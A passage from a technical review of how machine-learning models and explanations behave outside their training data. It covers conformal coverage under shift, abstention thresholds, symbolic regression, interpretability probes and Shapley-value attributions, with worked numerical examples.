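| Ensemble of five networks | 96% | 91% | 60% | 41% |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% | 67% |
| Weighted conformal, answered queries only | 96% | 95% | 88% | 36% |

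The figures are averages over the datasets, and interval widths are shares of the full output range. The 11 methods that always give a finite interval covered 46% of cases on the five extrapolation datasets and 81% on the other two.

How each model type behaves outside its training data explains much of this. For the most heavily glazed buildings, two tree-based methods predicted an average heating load of 22.8, the average they had learned at the edge of the training data, but the true average was 25.4. Tree-based intervals covered 2% to 4% of those buildings. One Gaussian process covered every naval query, but its intervals were twice as wide as the whole range of outputs.

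The weighted method returned infinite intervals for 98% of queries on the extrapolation datasets, as the theory requires. It still gave finite intervals for about eight concrete samples per run, and only 67% of those intervals contained the true strength. The true ratio is unbounded for those samples, so the finite intervals must come from errors in the estimated ratio.

Weighting cannot correct the coverage failure seen with the pollution sensor. On any single feature, at most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the earlier range, so a range check would have flagged few of them. Yet the Gaussian process's monthly coverage was between 69% and 74% from December to March. The cold and the sensor's ageing had changed the relation between its readings and the pollution level, and weighting corrects only for changes in the inputs.

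Lee used the COVID-19 pandemic as a natural experiment, with models for eight tasks on the same supply-chain records, such as predicting an order's shipping conditions. Lee trained the models on records from before February 2020, calibrated them on records from February to July, and tested them on later months. Coverage ranged from 12.4% to 99.9% against a 90% target. In two of the worst tasks, the main feature was a document number, and the test data contained almost none of the numbers seen in training.

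Standard tests for distribution shift flagged all eight tasks, but the size of the detected shift was almost unrelated to the loss of coverage. Lee also tried an adaptive method that adjusts the sets as true outcomes arrive. It restored much of the coverage, but on a task with 459 possible labels, the sets grew to include 74% to 89% of them.

Coverage was even lower in a medical study. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five models to detect kidney disease in patients from a hospital in India and applied them to 97 patients from Boston. Coverage fell from 80–98% to 21–25%, against a target of 90%. One model returned an empty set, which cannot contain the right diagnosis, for more than half the Boston patients. The study is weaker evidence about extrapolation, though, because seven of the 24 features were missing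 in Boston. Eniolade filled them with typical Indian values, and the models then ranked patients about as well as chance.

### Declining to answer

An abstention rule lets a system decline a query or refer it to a person. The system computes a score s(x) for how trustworthy its answer seems and answers only if s(x) is at least a threshold t. The score can come from the detectors described earlier, the model's confidence or the width of an interval. Raising t should lower the error rate among answered queries, but it also lowers the share of queries answered.

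*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold with an exact binomial test. Suppose a hospital wants 95% confidence that at most 10% of answers are wrong. If the true error rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no errors in n answered cases would be 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 29. So 29 labelled answers without an error are enough to certify a threshold chosen in advance. With one error, the hospital needs 46 cases.

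Priye and colleagues test thresholds in a fixed order, from strict to lenient, and keep the last one that passes before the first failure. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best would make it more likely that one passes by chance. The labelled cases must be new and come from the distribution on which the system will be used, so a threshold certified on adults is not certified for infants.

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, measured abstention on text that changed over time. One model predicted whether Telegram messages about the war in Ukraine would be forwarded often or rarely, based on their text. They trained it on messages from January 2026, and by May its conformal coverage had fallen from 93% to 82%, against a target of 90%. They then ranked queries by a risk score that needs no labels.

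| Share answered | Error, Telegram | Error, Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29% | 32% |
| 70% | 23% | 27% |
| 50% | 19% | 23% |

The Reddit model predicted how much engagement climate posts would receive. If it answers only half of 100 Telegram messages, it makes about 10 errors instead of 29. The 50 messages it declines therefore include about 19 it would have got wrong and 31 it would have got right. Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on how serious an error is and on whether someone else can answer the declined messages.

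Abstention can also become less effective as the shift grows. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested classifiers on artificial shifts and on tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data. As the shift grew, accuracy on answered cases fell further below what a perfect ranking of easy and hard cases would achieve. In many systems, the score used to decide when to abstain is also a learned function and has to extrapolate too.

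### Average coverage and one person's case

A 90% coverage guarantee is an average over many queries. Suppose 90% of a hospital's patients are adults, whose intervals contain the true value 98% of the time, and 10% are infants, whose intervals contain it 18% of the time. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 18% = 90%. The guarantee holds, but parents who took 90% as the probability for their infant would be badly misled.

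The guarantee also averages over possible calibration samples. With 99 calibration examples, the long-run coverage of one system typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points, even without shift.

Differences in coverage between groups tend to widen when inputs shift. In Lawal and colleagues' tests with overlapping inputs, most methods covered their worst group 5 to 10 percentage points less often than the average. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that when the camera view, the people filmed or the sensor changed, average coverage fell, and coverage of the weakest class fell faster, almost to zero.

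Tibshirani and colleagues cite a proof that no method can usefully guarantee 90% coverage separately for every possible input. If a method does so for every distribution, its intervals must have infinite average length at any input that has zero probability of recurring exactly. No earlier patient has exactly the same measurements, so a useful guarantee for one patient requires an assumption about g, such as smoothness, even inside the training range.

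A guarantee for each of several groups is a workable compromise, but it needs labelled cases from every group. Priye and colleagues calculate how many are needed when a system errs on 5% of the cases it answers and the certificate allows 10%. A single group needs 179 answered cases for an 80% chance of obtaining the certificate. With fifty groups and the same overall confidence, each needs 450, or 13,407 if the true error rate is 9%. A hospital that has never treated infants cannot obtain a certificate for them, however many adults it has treated.

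## Recovering a rule that predicts outputs beyond the data

A hospital that cannot certify its dosing model for infants may still want to know how the model handles an infant's record. It can use a compact rule r, a formula or short procedure that a person can work through to predict the model's outputs. Someone finds the rule from the model's data, behaviour or internal workings, then checks its predictions on inputs not used to find it.

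Freeborn bases his account of understanding on a similar standard from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A pattern in data is real if its description is shorter than a list of the data and predicts existing or future data much better than chance. However accurate it is, a table of a million stored outputs does not meet this standard because it is not shorter than the data.

A rule can predict the learned function f, the true function g, or neither. The rule "0.5x up to x = 0.5, then 1.5x − 0.5" reproduces the small network exactly on [0, 1]. At x = 3 it still matches the network's output of 4, but the true value is 9, which the rule x² predicts. We can check a rule against f at any input by running f, but checking it against g requires a measurement.

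### How a search finds a formula

Ordinary regression adjusts the numbers in a formula that someone chose in advance. Symbolic regression also searches for the formula itself, which it assembles from operators such as +, × and sin. Most programs use a genetic algorithm (Desmond, 2025, *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*). The program starts with a population of random formulas and discards those that fit the data badly. It makes new formulas from the survivors, either by changing one part of a formula (mutation, such as changing x + x to x × x) or by swapping parts between two formulas (crossover). It repeats these steps until a formula is accurate enough or time runs out.

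Because some polynomial fits any finite set of points exactly, the search also has to favour simple formulas. Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026), in *ERBench*, give the usual objective:

average error on the data + λ · complexity of the formula.

Complexity is often the number of parts in the formula, where a part is an operator, variable or constant. The table applies this objective to the three training points of the running example, with λ = 0.001.

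| Formula | Parts | Mean squared error | Error plus penalty | Prediction at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0.0208 | 0.0218 | 3 |
| x × x | 3 | 0 | 0.003 | 9 |
| The small network | 11 | 0 | 0.011 | 4 |

The search selects x × x, which is correct. If λ, which the data do not determine, were above about 0.0104, the search would select x instead, and the prediction at x = 3 would fall from 9 to 3.

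Many programs avoid choosing λ by returning the most accurate formula at each level of complexity, a list called the Pareto front. Desmond objects that the user must then pick one by a rule of thumb, and that this choice can radically change the result. He proposes measuring error and complexity in the same unit, the amount of information needed to transmit the data using the formula. A formula with k parts, drawn from n distinct symbols, takes k · ln n units to transmit. The error adds −ln L, where L is the highest probability the formula can give to the data, and the values of any constants add more.

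For x × x, k is 3 and n is 2, so the formula's complexity penalty is about 2.1. For the small network, k is 11 and n is 6 if all constants count as one symbol, so its penalty is about 19.7 before including the values of its constants. To score better than x × x, the network would have to make the data about 40 million times more probable, which is impossible because x × x already fits perfectly.

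A genetic algorithm can also miss the best formula. Desmond tested six programs on 100,000 noise-free points from the standard normal curve, a function of one variable. Only two identified the curve, and only one found its simplest form. That program, Exhaustive Symbolic Regression, tries every formula up to a size limit. A full run up to complexity 10 takes about 200 hours of processor time, and the time grows exponentially with complexity, so the program is guaranteed to find the best formula only among short ones.

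### Choosing from a fixed library

Sparse equation discovery reduces the search by fixing a library of possible terms. The best-known method is SINDy, short for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, which Steven Brunton and colleagues introduced in 2016. It looks for an equation that gives a system's rate of change. For one quantity x and a library of powers, the equation has the form

rate of change of x = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + c₃x³.

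The method fits the coefficients to measured rates while pushing as many of them as possible to zero. A common way is to add λ · (|c₀| + |c₁| + |c₂| + |c₃|) to the squared error. The few remaining terms form a rule that a person can read, and a computer can integrate it forward in time from any starting value.

Kahlmeyer and colleagues point out that such methods can recover only formulas that the library can express. Suppose a population really grows at the rate x/(1 + x), which levels off as x increases, and the library contains only powers up to x². The rule 5x/6 − x²/3 matches the true rate at x = 0, 0.5 and 1, and stays within 0.014 of it between 0 and 1. At x = 3 the rule gives a rate of −0.5, so the population would shrink, while the true rate is 0.75. The rule also predicts that the population will settle at 2.5, although under the true equation it grows forever. Adding x/(1 + x)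 to the library would solve the problem, but someone would have to think of including that term.

### When the wrong formula fits best

A complexity penalty helps with extrapolation only if the true function is simple. If the true function is the rival h from the first section, x² fits the data from [0, 1] just as well and has a shorter formula. Every sensible penalty therefore selects x², which is off by 5 at x = 3.

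Dakhmouche and Gorji make the preference for simplicity more precise by counting the bits needed to write down a differential equation that the function satisfies. Sine satisfies y″ = −y. For the degree-9 polynomial that closely matches sine inside the training range, the simplest linear equation with constant coefficients is y⁽¹⁰⁾ = 0. This measure seems to favor sine, which is the wrong choice if the data came from the polynomial. Dakhmouche and Gorji present the preference as a hypothesis, and no data from inside the range can confirm it.

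Kahlmeyer and colleagues illustrate failed extrapolation with a cooling object, whose temperature approaches that of the room exponentially. They fitted polynomials to the first 35 minutes and chose among them with a standard penalty for extra coefficients. The chosen polynomial was very accurate over that period but later predicted temperatures below that of the room. Every polynomial would have failed in some way, since all except constants eventually grow or fall without limit. The genetic program PySR, which could use exponentials, found a formula that extrapolated much better.

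In real research, the true formula is usually unknown. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (2022) applied the exhaustive search to two sets of measurements of the universe's expansion. The formula from the standard cosmological model ranked 38th on one and 34th on the other. If the standard model is right, dozens of wrong formulas describe these data more efficiently. Physicists' confidence in the model also rests on evidence the search did not use, including theory and other kinds of observations.

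The range of the data can hide a formula's most important behaviour. *Exhaustive Canonical Skeletons Generation* (2026) criticises a popular collection of physics formulas for this reason. The collection includes Newton's law of gravity, in which the force between two objects at distance r is proportional to 1/r². In the data, one object is between 3 and 4 on each axis and the other is between 1 and 2, so r is always between about 1.7 and 5.2. A program can score well on this problem with a formula that behaves quite differently from Newton's law at very short or very long distances.

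Some newer systems add evidence from theory. Kahlmeyer and colleagues describe AI-Descartes, which generates formulas from data and then uses an automated theorem prover to check whether they follow from known laws. A related system, AI-Hilbert, searches for a formula that fits the data and is nearly derivable from the known laws. It can also output a computer-checkable proof of the derivation. Such a proof can support a formula outside the range of the data, but only where the laws it starts from hold.

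### Turning a network into a formula

Symbolic distillation fits a formula to a trained network instead of to the original data. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues developed a version for graph networks in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020). One part of a graph network computes a message for each link between two objects. Another adds up the messages that reach each object and uses the sum to update that object. Cranmer and colleagues fitted a formula to each part separately, combined the formulas and refitted the constants to the data.

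Splitting the network makes the search much smaller. If each of two parts could be any of a billion formulas, searching for both at once involves 10¹⁸ combinations, while searching for them separately involves only two billion formulas. Cranmer and colleagues chose the formula on the Pareto front at which the logarithm of the error dropped most per unit of added complexity.

One test of the method used a simulation with 215,854 clumps of dark matter, called halos. The goal was to use nearby halos to predict how much denser than average the matter around each halo is. The resulting formula adds up a contribution from each neighbour that depends on the neighbour's mass and shrinks with distance. Its average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand.

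To test extrapolation, they removed the densest 20% of the halos, repeated the whole procedure on the rest and obtained a formula of the same form.

| Model | Average error, training halos | Average error, densest halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula extracted from it | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula was less accurate than the network on the training halos but much more accurate on the densest ones. The result is striking, but it comes from one dataset and one split. The split also depends on the outcome rather than the inputs, so some of the densest halos may have had fairly ordinary neighbours.

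Because the formula predicts the simulation more accurately than the network does, it describes the network poorly. If two models have average errors of 0.142 and 0.089 on the same cases, their outputs must differ by at least 0.053 on average. Using the formula to explain the network's predictions for dense halos would therefore misstate those predictions.

In the running example, suppose we distil the small network f from its outputs on all of [0, 1]. The formula max(0.5x, 1.5x − 0.5) matches the network exactly and has nine parts. The formula x × x has three parts and a mean squared error of about 0.002. If λ is 0.001, x × x has the lower penalised error, so distillation selects it. This removes the kink, which is in the network but not in the true function g, so the formula predicts g better but explains f worse. If the true function had been the rival h, distillation would have given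 the same formula, which would then be wrong about both the network and the true function at x = 3.

Researchers can test for both outcomes. *Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression* (2025) tests its formulas and the networks behind them on the same 10,000 points, drawn from a range that extends to twice the original limits of each variable. For one of its test problems, three other programs returned quite different formulas, one of which nested several exponential and hyperbolic functions. A formula like that is hard for a person to use as an explanation, even if it predicts well.

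### Results on recent benchmarks

Benchmarks for symbolic regression use data from known formulas, so researchers can check whether a program has found the right one. ERBench keeps 1,000 formulas secret and releases only data points. It counts a formula as recovered if its values at 1,000 random points match those of the true formula, apart from at most a constant offset or a constant factor. Each variable at these points lies between −100 and 100, whatever the range of the training data, so the check usually tests extrapolation too.

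With default settings, PySR recovered 29% of the formulas and an older genetic program, gplearn, recovered 5%. Three other programs recovered essentially none. On a collection of physics formulas, PySR recovered nearly all of those with one to three operators but almost none of those with more than 13.

E2E, one of the programs with no recoveries, is a pretrained transformer that takes data points and outputs a formula. Such a program is itself a learned function whose inputs are datasets, so it can fail on datasets unlike those it was trained on. When Kahlmeyer and colleagues tested three such programs on points from x², each program's recovery rate fell sharply as the points were shifted away from its pretraining range.

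*SymbolicArena* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 programs on 50 tasks for up to three hours each. Its numerical score runs from 0 to 100, and a tenfold change in squared error relative to the variance of the true values moves the score by about seven points. A model that always returned the average would score about 14. The symbolic score measures how closely a program's formula matches the true one. The table shows six of the programs.

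| Program | Inside the range | Outside | Outside, after 5% noise in training | Symbolic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iMCTS | 78 | 73 | 41 | 42 |
| PySR | 70 | 66 | 36 | 45 |
| FePySR | 60 | 55 | 37 | 48 |
| E2ESR | 57 | 42 | 26 | 30 |
| LLM-SR | 43 | 33 | 23 | 36 |
| gplearn | 31 | 25 | 24 | 28 |

All 15 programs did worse outside the training distribution. PySR's relative error grew only about fourfold, while E2ESR's grew roughly 100-fold. The programs ranked almost the same inside and outside the distribution, with a correlation of 0.98. In-range error is therefore a useful guide for choosing a program when the true rule is a short formula and the data are clean. It doesn't follow that the formula with the lowest in-range error on a particular dataset will extrapolate best.

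Noise had a much larger effect. Adding noise equal to 5% of the outcome's standard deviation lowered the two best programs' scores outside the range by more than 30 points. This drop overstates how often they chose the wrong form, because noise also shifts the constants in a correct formula, and even tiny errors lower the score. The symbolic score of iMCTS fell only from 42 to 36.

Accurate prediction also doesn't require an exact match. In one run, PySR returned the true formula plus about 0.00000001, and the language model used to judge equivalence marked it as not equivalent. The added constant makes no practical difference at any input. A term such as 0.00000001·eˣ would be just as harmless near zero, but it would exceed 15 million at x = 35.

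*LLM-SRBench* (2025) uses 239 tasks to test programs that propose formulas with large language models. Because a language model may have memorized famous equations, the benchmark rearranges known equations or adds invented terms to them. It reports that the best combination of program and model found the right form for 31.5% of the rearranged equations. On the tasks with invented terms, every program had a larger error outside the training range than inside it. Programs that found the right form more often were also more accurate outside the range, which is good evidence that recovering the form matters for extrapolation. The language models tested, such as GPT-4o-mini, are now old.

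Even so, *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) reports symbolic accuracy in single-digit percentages for the methods it compares on this benchmark. Numerical accuracy can be much higher. *L2G-SR* (2026) reports that, on one oscillator problem, its formulas were within 1% of the true value at 91% of the points outside the training range. But that figure excludes the 500 of 10,000 points with the largest relative errors. If all 500 missed the 1% limit, the share would be about 87%. Anyone who relies on a formula outside the data needs to know about its worst errors, which this scoring removes.

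### Reading the rule from the network itself

Researchers can study the network's weights and activations to find out how it computes its outputs, instead of fitting a formula to them. An account of the mechanism can cover inputs that nobody has tried. In the small network, the second unit is off whenever x is above 0.5, which both explains the output and proves what it is, even at x = 3 million.

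The mechanism is rarely so easy to see in a larger network. Cranmer and colleagues trained graph networks on simulated particles and checked whether the messages between particles corresponded to physical forces. In networks with 100 unrestricted message components, the true forces explained at most 4% of the variation in the most active components. With a penalty that pushed most components towards zero, they explained 97% or more for springs and for two kinds of gravity-like force. For electrically charged particles they still explained less than 1%, but limiting the messages to two or three components raised this to at least 94%. Whether someone can read a rule from a network depends heavily on how it was trained.

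Modular addition is a well-known success. Neel Nanda and colleagues, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, published in 2023, trained a small transformer to add two numbers a and b and return the remainder after division by 113. They found that the network represents each number as a set of angles. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the sine and cosine of 2πka/113. The network combines these by the standard identity

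cos(u + v) = cos u · cos v − sin u · sin v

and its counterpart for the sine, which turn the angles of a and b into the angle of a + b. It then gives each possible answer c a score close to a sum, over a few frequencies, of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With k = 1 alone, the neighbouring answer would score 0.998, which is hard to tell apart from 1. A term with k = 52 gives that neighbour −0.97, so combining several frequencies separates the answers clearly.

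This rule predicts the network's answers on pairs that were absent from training. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, so the result shows that training can produce a general method within a fixed set of inputs. The experiment cannot test whether the network would handle larger numbers, because the network has no way to receive a number such as 200 as an input.

Jason Gross and colleagues turned such accounts into proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They studied small transformers that return the largest number in a short list. Running such a network on every possible list would prove its accuracy, but there are about 16.8 million lists of just four numbers between 0 and 63. A shorter proof uses the network's mechanism. It shows that the network gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies whatever it attends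 to, and it bounds the error of each step.

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts of it gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was small irregularities in the weights that fit no simple description. A proof has to allow for the worst case of each, and together these allowances loosen the bound. General-purpose verifiers lose precision in a similar way when they bound units separately. The proofs also depend on knowing the correct output, which is possible here because the task is to find the largest number in a list.

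### Longer inputs and larger graphs

A list or text can fall outside the training range just by being longer. Whether a transformer handles longer inputs correctly depends on the task. Suppose a transformer reads strings of zeros and ones, and its attention averages over all positions. It can decide whether ones are in the majority at any length by comparing the average with 0.5. To decide whether the number of ones is odd, it has to change its answer whenever a single symbol changes, but the effect of that change on the average shrinks as the string gets longer, from 0.1 for 10 symbols to 0.001 for 1,000.

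Xinting Huang and colleagues developed a general theory of such differences in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, published in 2024. They characterise the functions that an idealised learning procedure, which favours simple solutions, can identify from sufficiently long inputs and then extend to all longer ones. In their experiments, the theory predicted well which tasks transformers would extend successfully. The transformers succeeded on majority, for example, but failed on the odd-or-even task. Because the theorem covers the idealised procedure, it can help predict the results of ordinary training but can't guarantee them.

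Wittig and colleagues, whose theorem on graph networks appeared earlier, study a similar question for graphs. One of their examples is the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds the shortest distance from a starting point to every other point. Each round updates the distance d(v) of a point v to

the smallest value of d(u) + (length of the link from u to v), over all neighbours u,

or keeps the old value if that is smaller. A ReLU network can compute this exactly, because the smaller of a and b equals a − ReLU(a − b). The same update applies at every point, so a network that has learned it can run on a graph of any size. The number of layers still sets a limit. A network with five layers can pass information along at most five links, so it cannot find a shortest path that has six.

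Their theorem guarantees that if the training loss, including the Lipschitz penalty, is below a certain threshold, the error is below a chosen ε on every graph in the class. A developer can check this condition after training. For Bellman–Ford, they add a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, which substantially reduces the number of training graphs required for the proof. They also prove that standard graph networks cannot learn a wide range of other algorithms, and design more expressive networks for those. The guarantee is stronger than a test on a few large graphs, but it applies to an algorithm that people already know, and nobody could establish the premises in the same way for an unknown target.

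### When a simplified account stops matching the model

An account of a network's internals nearly always leaves something out, and what it leaves out may matter only outside the training range. In the small network, the first unit, ReLU(x), is never off on [0, 1]. An analyst who looked only at those inputs might replace it with x and describe the network as

1.5x + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.5.

This rule matches the network exactly on the whole training range and for every larger input, but at x = −2 it gives −1, while the network returns 2.

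Dan Friedman and colleagues tested for this problem in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). They trained transformers on controlled tasks, including sequences of nested brackets, then simplified the internal representations with common methods that reduce dimensions or group similar points. The simplified models' outputs consistently matched the originals' more closely on inputs like the training data than on inputs with new structures. In some cases the original handled the new structures correctly and the simplified version failed, while in others the simplified version generalised better, much as Cranmer and colleagues' formula did.

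Freeborn's "fractured understanding hypothesis" may be a reason to expect such gaps. He argues that deep networks often capture real regularities but spread them over many fragments, each reliable only in a limited region. A short rule may describe the fragments in use on the training data and omit others that become active elsewhere. The hypothesis is about typical networks, and the modular addition network, which uses one method for all its inputs, is an exception or at least a much simpler case.

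For large language models, researchers often settle for detecting a single property instead of recovering the whole computation. A probe is a simple classifier that they train on a model's internal activations to detect, for example, whether a request is harmful. A probe can fail under shift even when the information it needs is present. Call the outputs of the small network's two units u₁ = ReLU(x) and u₂ = ReLU(0.5 − x), and suppose the probe should detect whether x² is above 0.25. On [0, 1], two probes are both always right:

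u₁ > 0.5 and u₁ + 0.5·u₂ > 0.5.

At x = −1, u₁ is 0 and u₂ is 1.5. The true answer is yes, since x² is 1, but the probe that uses only u₁ outputs no. The other probe is right at every input, including −1. No labelled example from [0, 1] could have shown which probe to choose.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature corresponds to a concept a person can recognise. If so, a probe that uses these features might be less likely to depend on accidental patterns in its training examples. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on these features with ordinary probes on more than 100 datasets and under several difficult conditions, including a shift in the inputs. The features sometimes helped on individual datasets but gave no consistent advantage.

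A team at Google DeepMind reported a clearer failure the same year. They trained probes to detect harmful requests and tested them on kinds of requests absent from the training examples. Probes that used a small number of autoencoder features fitted the training examples well but did distinctly worse on the new requests. An ordinary linear probe on all the activations remained nearly perfect, but it does not provide a compact rule because it combines thousands of activations that a person cannot interpret individually.

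## Feature attributions that depend on inputs outside the data

When developers can't recover a compact rule from a model, they often use feature attributions, which give each input feature a share of an output or of the model's accuracy. Most methods calculate these shares by altering some features and running the model again. Many of the altered inputs never occur in the data, so the model has to extrapolate. For example, the explanation of a prediction for an ordinary patient can depend on the model's outputs for combinations of features that no patient could have.

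Suppose a hospital records each patient's temperature with two thermometers that always agree. Let x₁ and x₂ be the two readings, measured from the average, so that x₁ = x₂ in every record and both have mean zero. Consider two models,

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and f′(x₁, x₂) = 6x₁ − 5x₂,

where f′ is a second model and not the slope of f. They agree on every record, because 6x − 5x = x. If the second thermometer fails and shows the average, the input might be (1, 0), for which f outputs 1 and f′ outputs 6. A range check would not flag this input, since each reading is ordinary on its own, but it lies off the line that contains all the data.

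### Altering one feature at a time

Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, measures how much a model's error rises when someone shuffles one column of the data:

importance of feature j = average error with column j shuffled − average error on the original data.

Shuffling the second thermometer's column gives each patient someone else's reading. Suppose the outcome equals x₁ and the readings have variance 1. With squared error, the importances of the two readings are 2 and 0 for f, and 72 and 50 for f′. The two models predict equally well on every real record, so the difference comes entirely from the mismatched pairs. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) points out that measuring the importance of pregnancy this way requires predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

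A partial dependence plot shows the average output as one feature changes. For each value on the horizontal axis, the method sets the feature to that value in every record, keeps the other features unchanged and averages the model's outputs. For f′ and the first thermometer, the result is the line 6x₁. A reader could easily conclude that the output rises by 6 per degree, although among actual patients it rises by 1.

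LIME explains a single prediction by running the model on altered copies of the query. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the query. For f′ the fitted slopes are 6 and −5. Mittelstadt notes in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that such approximations are accurate only for a "slice" of the model, and that enlarging the slice makes them less simple or less insightful.

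Hooker and Mentch count LIME among the methods that do not extrapolate, because it describes the model close to actual data points. This is reasonable when the data fill the space around the query, but when two features are tightly linked, changing one of them even slightly can produce an input outside the data, as every change to a single reading does in the thermometer example. The gradient of f′, which is also (6, −5), likewise describes changes that are not found in any record.

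### Two kinds of Shapley value

SHAP is a family of methods based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The features are the members, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. A feature's share is the average amount it adds over all the orders in which the features could become known. With two features, the share of the first is

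φ₁ = ½·[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½·[v({1, 2}) − v({2})].

A model accepts only complete inputs, so computing v(S) requires filling in the unknown features. Marginal Shapley values fill them in from randomly chosen records, regardless of the known features' values. Conditional Shapley values use only records that match those values.

For f′ at (1, 1), the marginal method gives v({1}) = 6 × 1 − 5 × 0 = 6 and v({2}) = 6 × 0 − 5 × 1 = −5. The output is 1 when both readings are known, and the average output is 0 when neither is. The first reading's share is therefore ½·6 + ½·(1 + 5) = 6, and the second's is −5. In the conditional method, if one reading is 1, the other must be 1 too, so v({1}) = v({2}) = 1 and each reading's share is ½.

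| | f = x₁ | f′ = 6x₁ − 5x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Output at (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Marginal Shapley values at (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (6, −5) |
| Conditional Shapley values at (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Output at (1, 0) | 1 | 6 |

The marginal values show that the output of f′ would change sharply if one thermometer failed. The conditional values do not show this, because they depend only on the model's outputs on the data. In this example, one can even work out the output at (1, 0) from the marginal values, since f′ is linear and a reading of 0 contributes nothing. For a nonlinear model, each marginal value is an average over many altered inputs, so one generally cannot recover a particular output from it.

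Neither kind of value shows which model is right. If the patient's true temperature is 1 and the second thermometer fails, f is right and f′ is wrong. If the first thermometer fails instead, the input is (0, 1), and both models are wrong because f outputs 0 and f′ outputs −5.

### The argument over which to use

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) defends marginal values with a causal argument. A model's inputs cause its output in the sense that the computer calculates the output from them. To find the effect of one input, one should set it to a value and average over the ordinary distribution of the others, without letting them adjust to the change. The argument requires no knowledge of what causes what in the hospital, because it concerns only the model's calculation.

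They also show that conditional values can give credit to a feature the model ignores. In their example, two features are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability, and the model returns the first. At (1, 1) the output is ½ above average. The conditional method gives ¼ to each feature, while the marginal method gives ½ to the first and nothing to the second. Telling a patient that the second feature counted towards the result would misdescribe the calculation.

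The original justification for SHAP used conditional averages, and the software approximated these with marginal averages, which are easier to compute. Contrary to the usual view, Janzing and colleagues hold that the marginal averages were the right quantity all along, and that trying to improve on them by estimating the conditional averages was a mistake.

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend conditional values. They object to marginal values mainly because these depend on the model's outputs outside its training range, where it may behave erratically. For example, combining some pixels from one image of a digit with the rest from another produces a jumble. They also argue that models with the same outputs on the data should get the same explanation. Otherwise, developers can build a model that misleads explanation methods based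 on altered inputs.

The disagreement matters for fairness. Suppose x₂ records a protected characteristic and x₁ is a perfect proxy for it. A model that returns x₁ and a model that returns x₂ then agree on every person in the data. Marginal values give x₂ no credit in the first model and all the credit in the second, while conditional values give it half in both. An auditor needs marginal values to find out whether the model uses the protected field, and conditional values to find out whether its outputs carry information about the protected characteristic.

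Frye and colleagues tested marginal and conditional explanations on a detector of unusual records. In ordinary records, all 20 features were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In unusual records, the first five features followed the opposite value. The detector classified every record correctly. An explanation counted as wrong if it did not give those five features the five largest attributions. Marginal explanations were wrong for a quarter of the unusual records at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, while conditional explanations were wrong far less often.

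They attribute the errors to uncontrolled behaviour outside the data. But combining features from two records often creates an unusual record, so the detector was arguably right to flag many of the altered inputs. The test is good evidence that marginal values can obscure why a record stands out from the data, even if the model's outputs for the altered inputs are sensible.

In another experiment, they trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict whether people had used LSD based on their answers to ten yes-or-no questions about other drugs. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the questions and calculated how much accuracy each question added. These results agreed with the original forest's conditional values. So when a model predicts well, its conditional values describe how informative each feature is about the outcome, which is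 a fact about the data as much as about the model.

Conditional values are also hard to estimate when there are many features, because few or no records match a given combination of known values. The averages then have to come from another learned model, and errors in that model become errors in the explanation.

### When shuffling misleads about importance

Hooker and Mentch measured how far extrapolation distorts permutation importance. They simulated 2,000 records in which the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus slight noise, so the correct ranking of the features was known. The first five features had equal weights. When the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for random forests, neural networks and linear regression. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, the rankings from the forests and networks placed these two above the other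 three equally weighted features, and often above a feature whose weight was 20% larger. The ranking from linear regression was still correct.

A simpler simulation explains the forests' error. The outcome depended only on x₁, but x₂ was highly correlated with x₁. Near the data, the forest's output depended almost entirely on x₁. No records combined a high x₁ with a low x₂, so in that corner each tree used the average of records from either the high end or the low end of the data, and the forest's output depended on both features. Shuffling x₂ moved many records into such corners, which made x₂ look important although it was irrelevant to the outcome.

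The forest does depend on x₂ in those corners, so the importance score accurately describes the model's behaviour on the shuffled data. It misleads readers who take it to describe ordinary cases or the true relation. Linear regression avoided the problem because the true relation was linear, so its extrapolation was correct.

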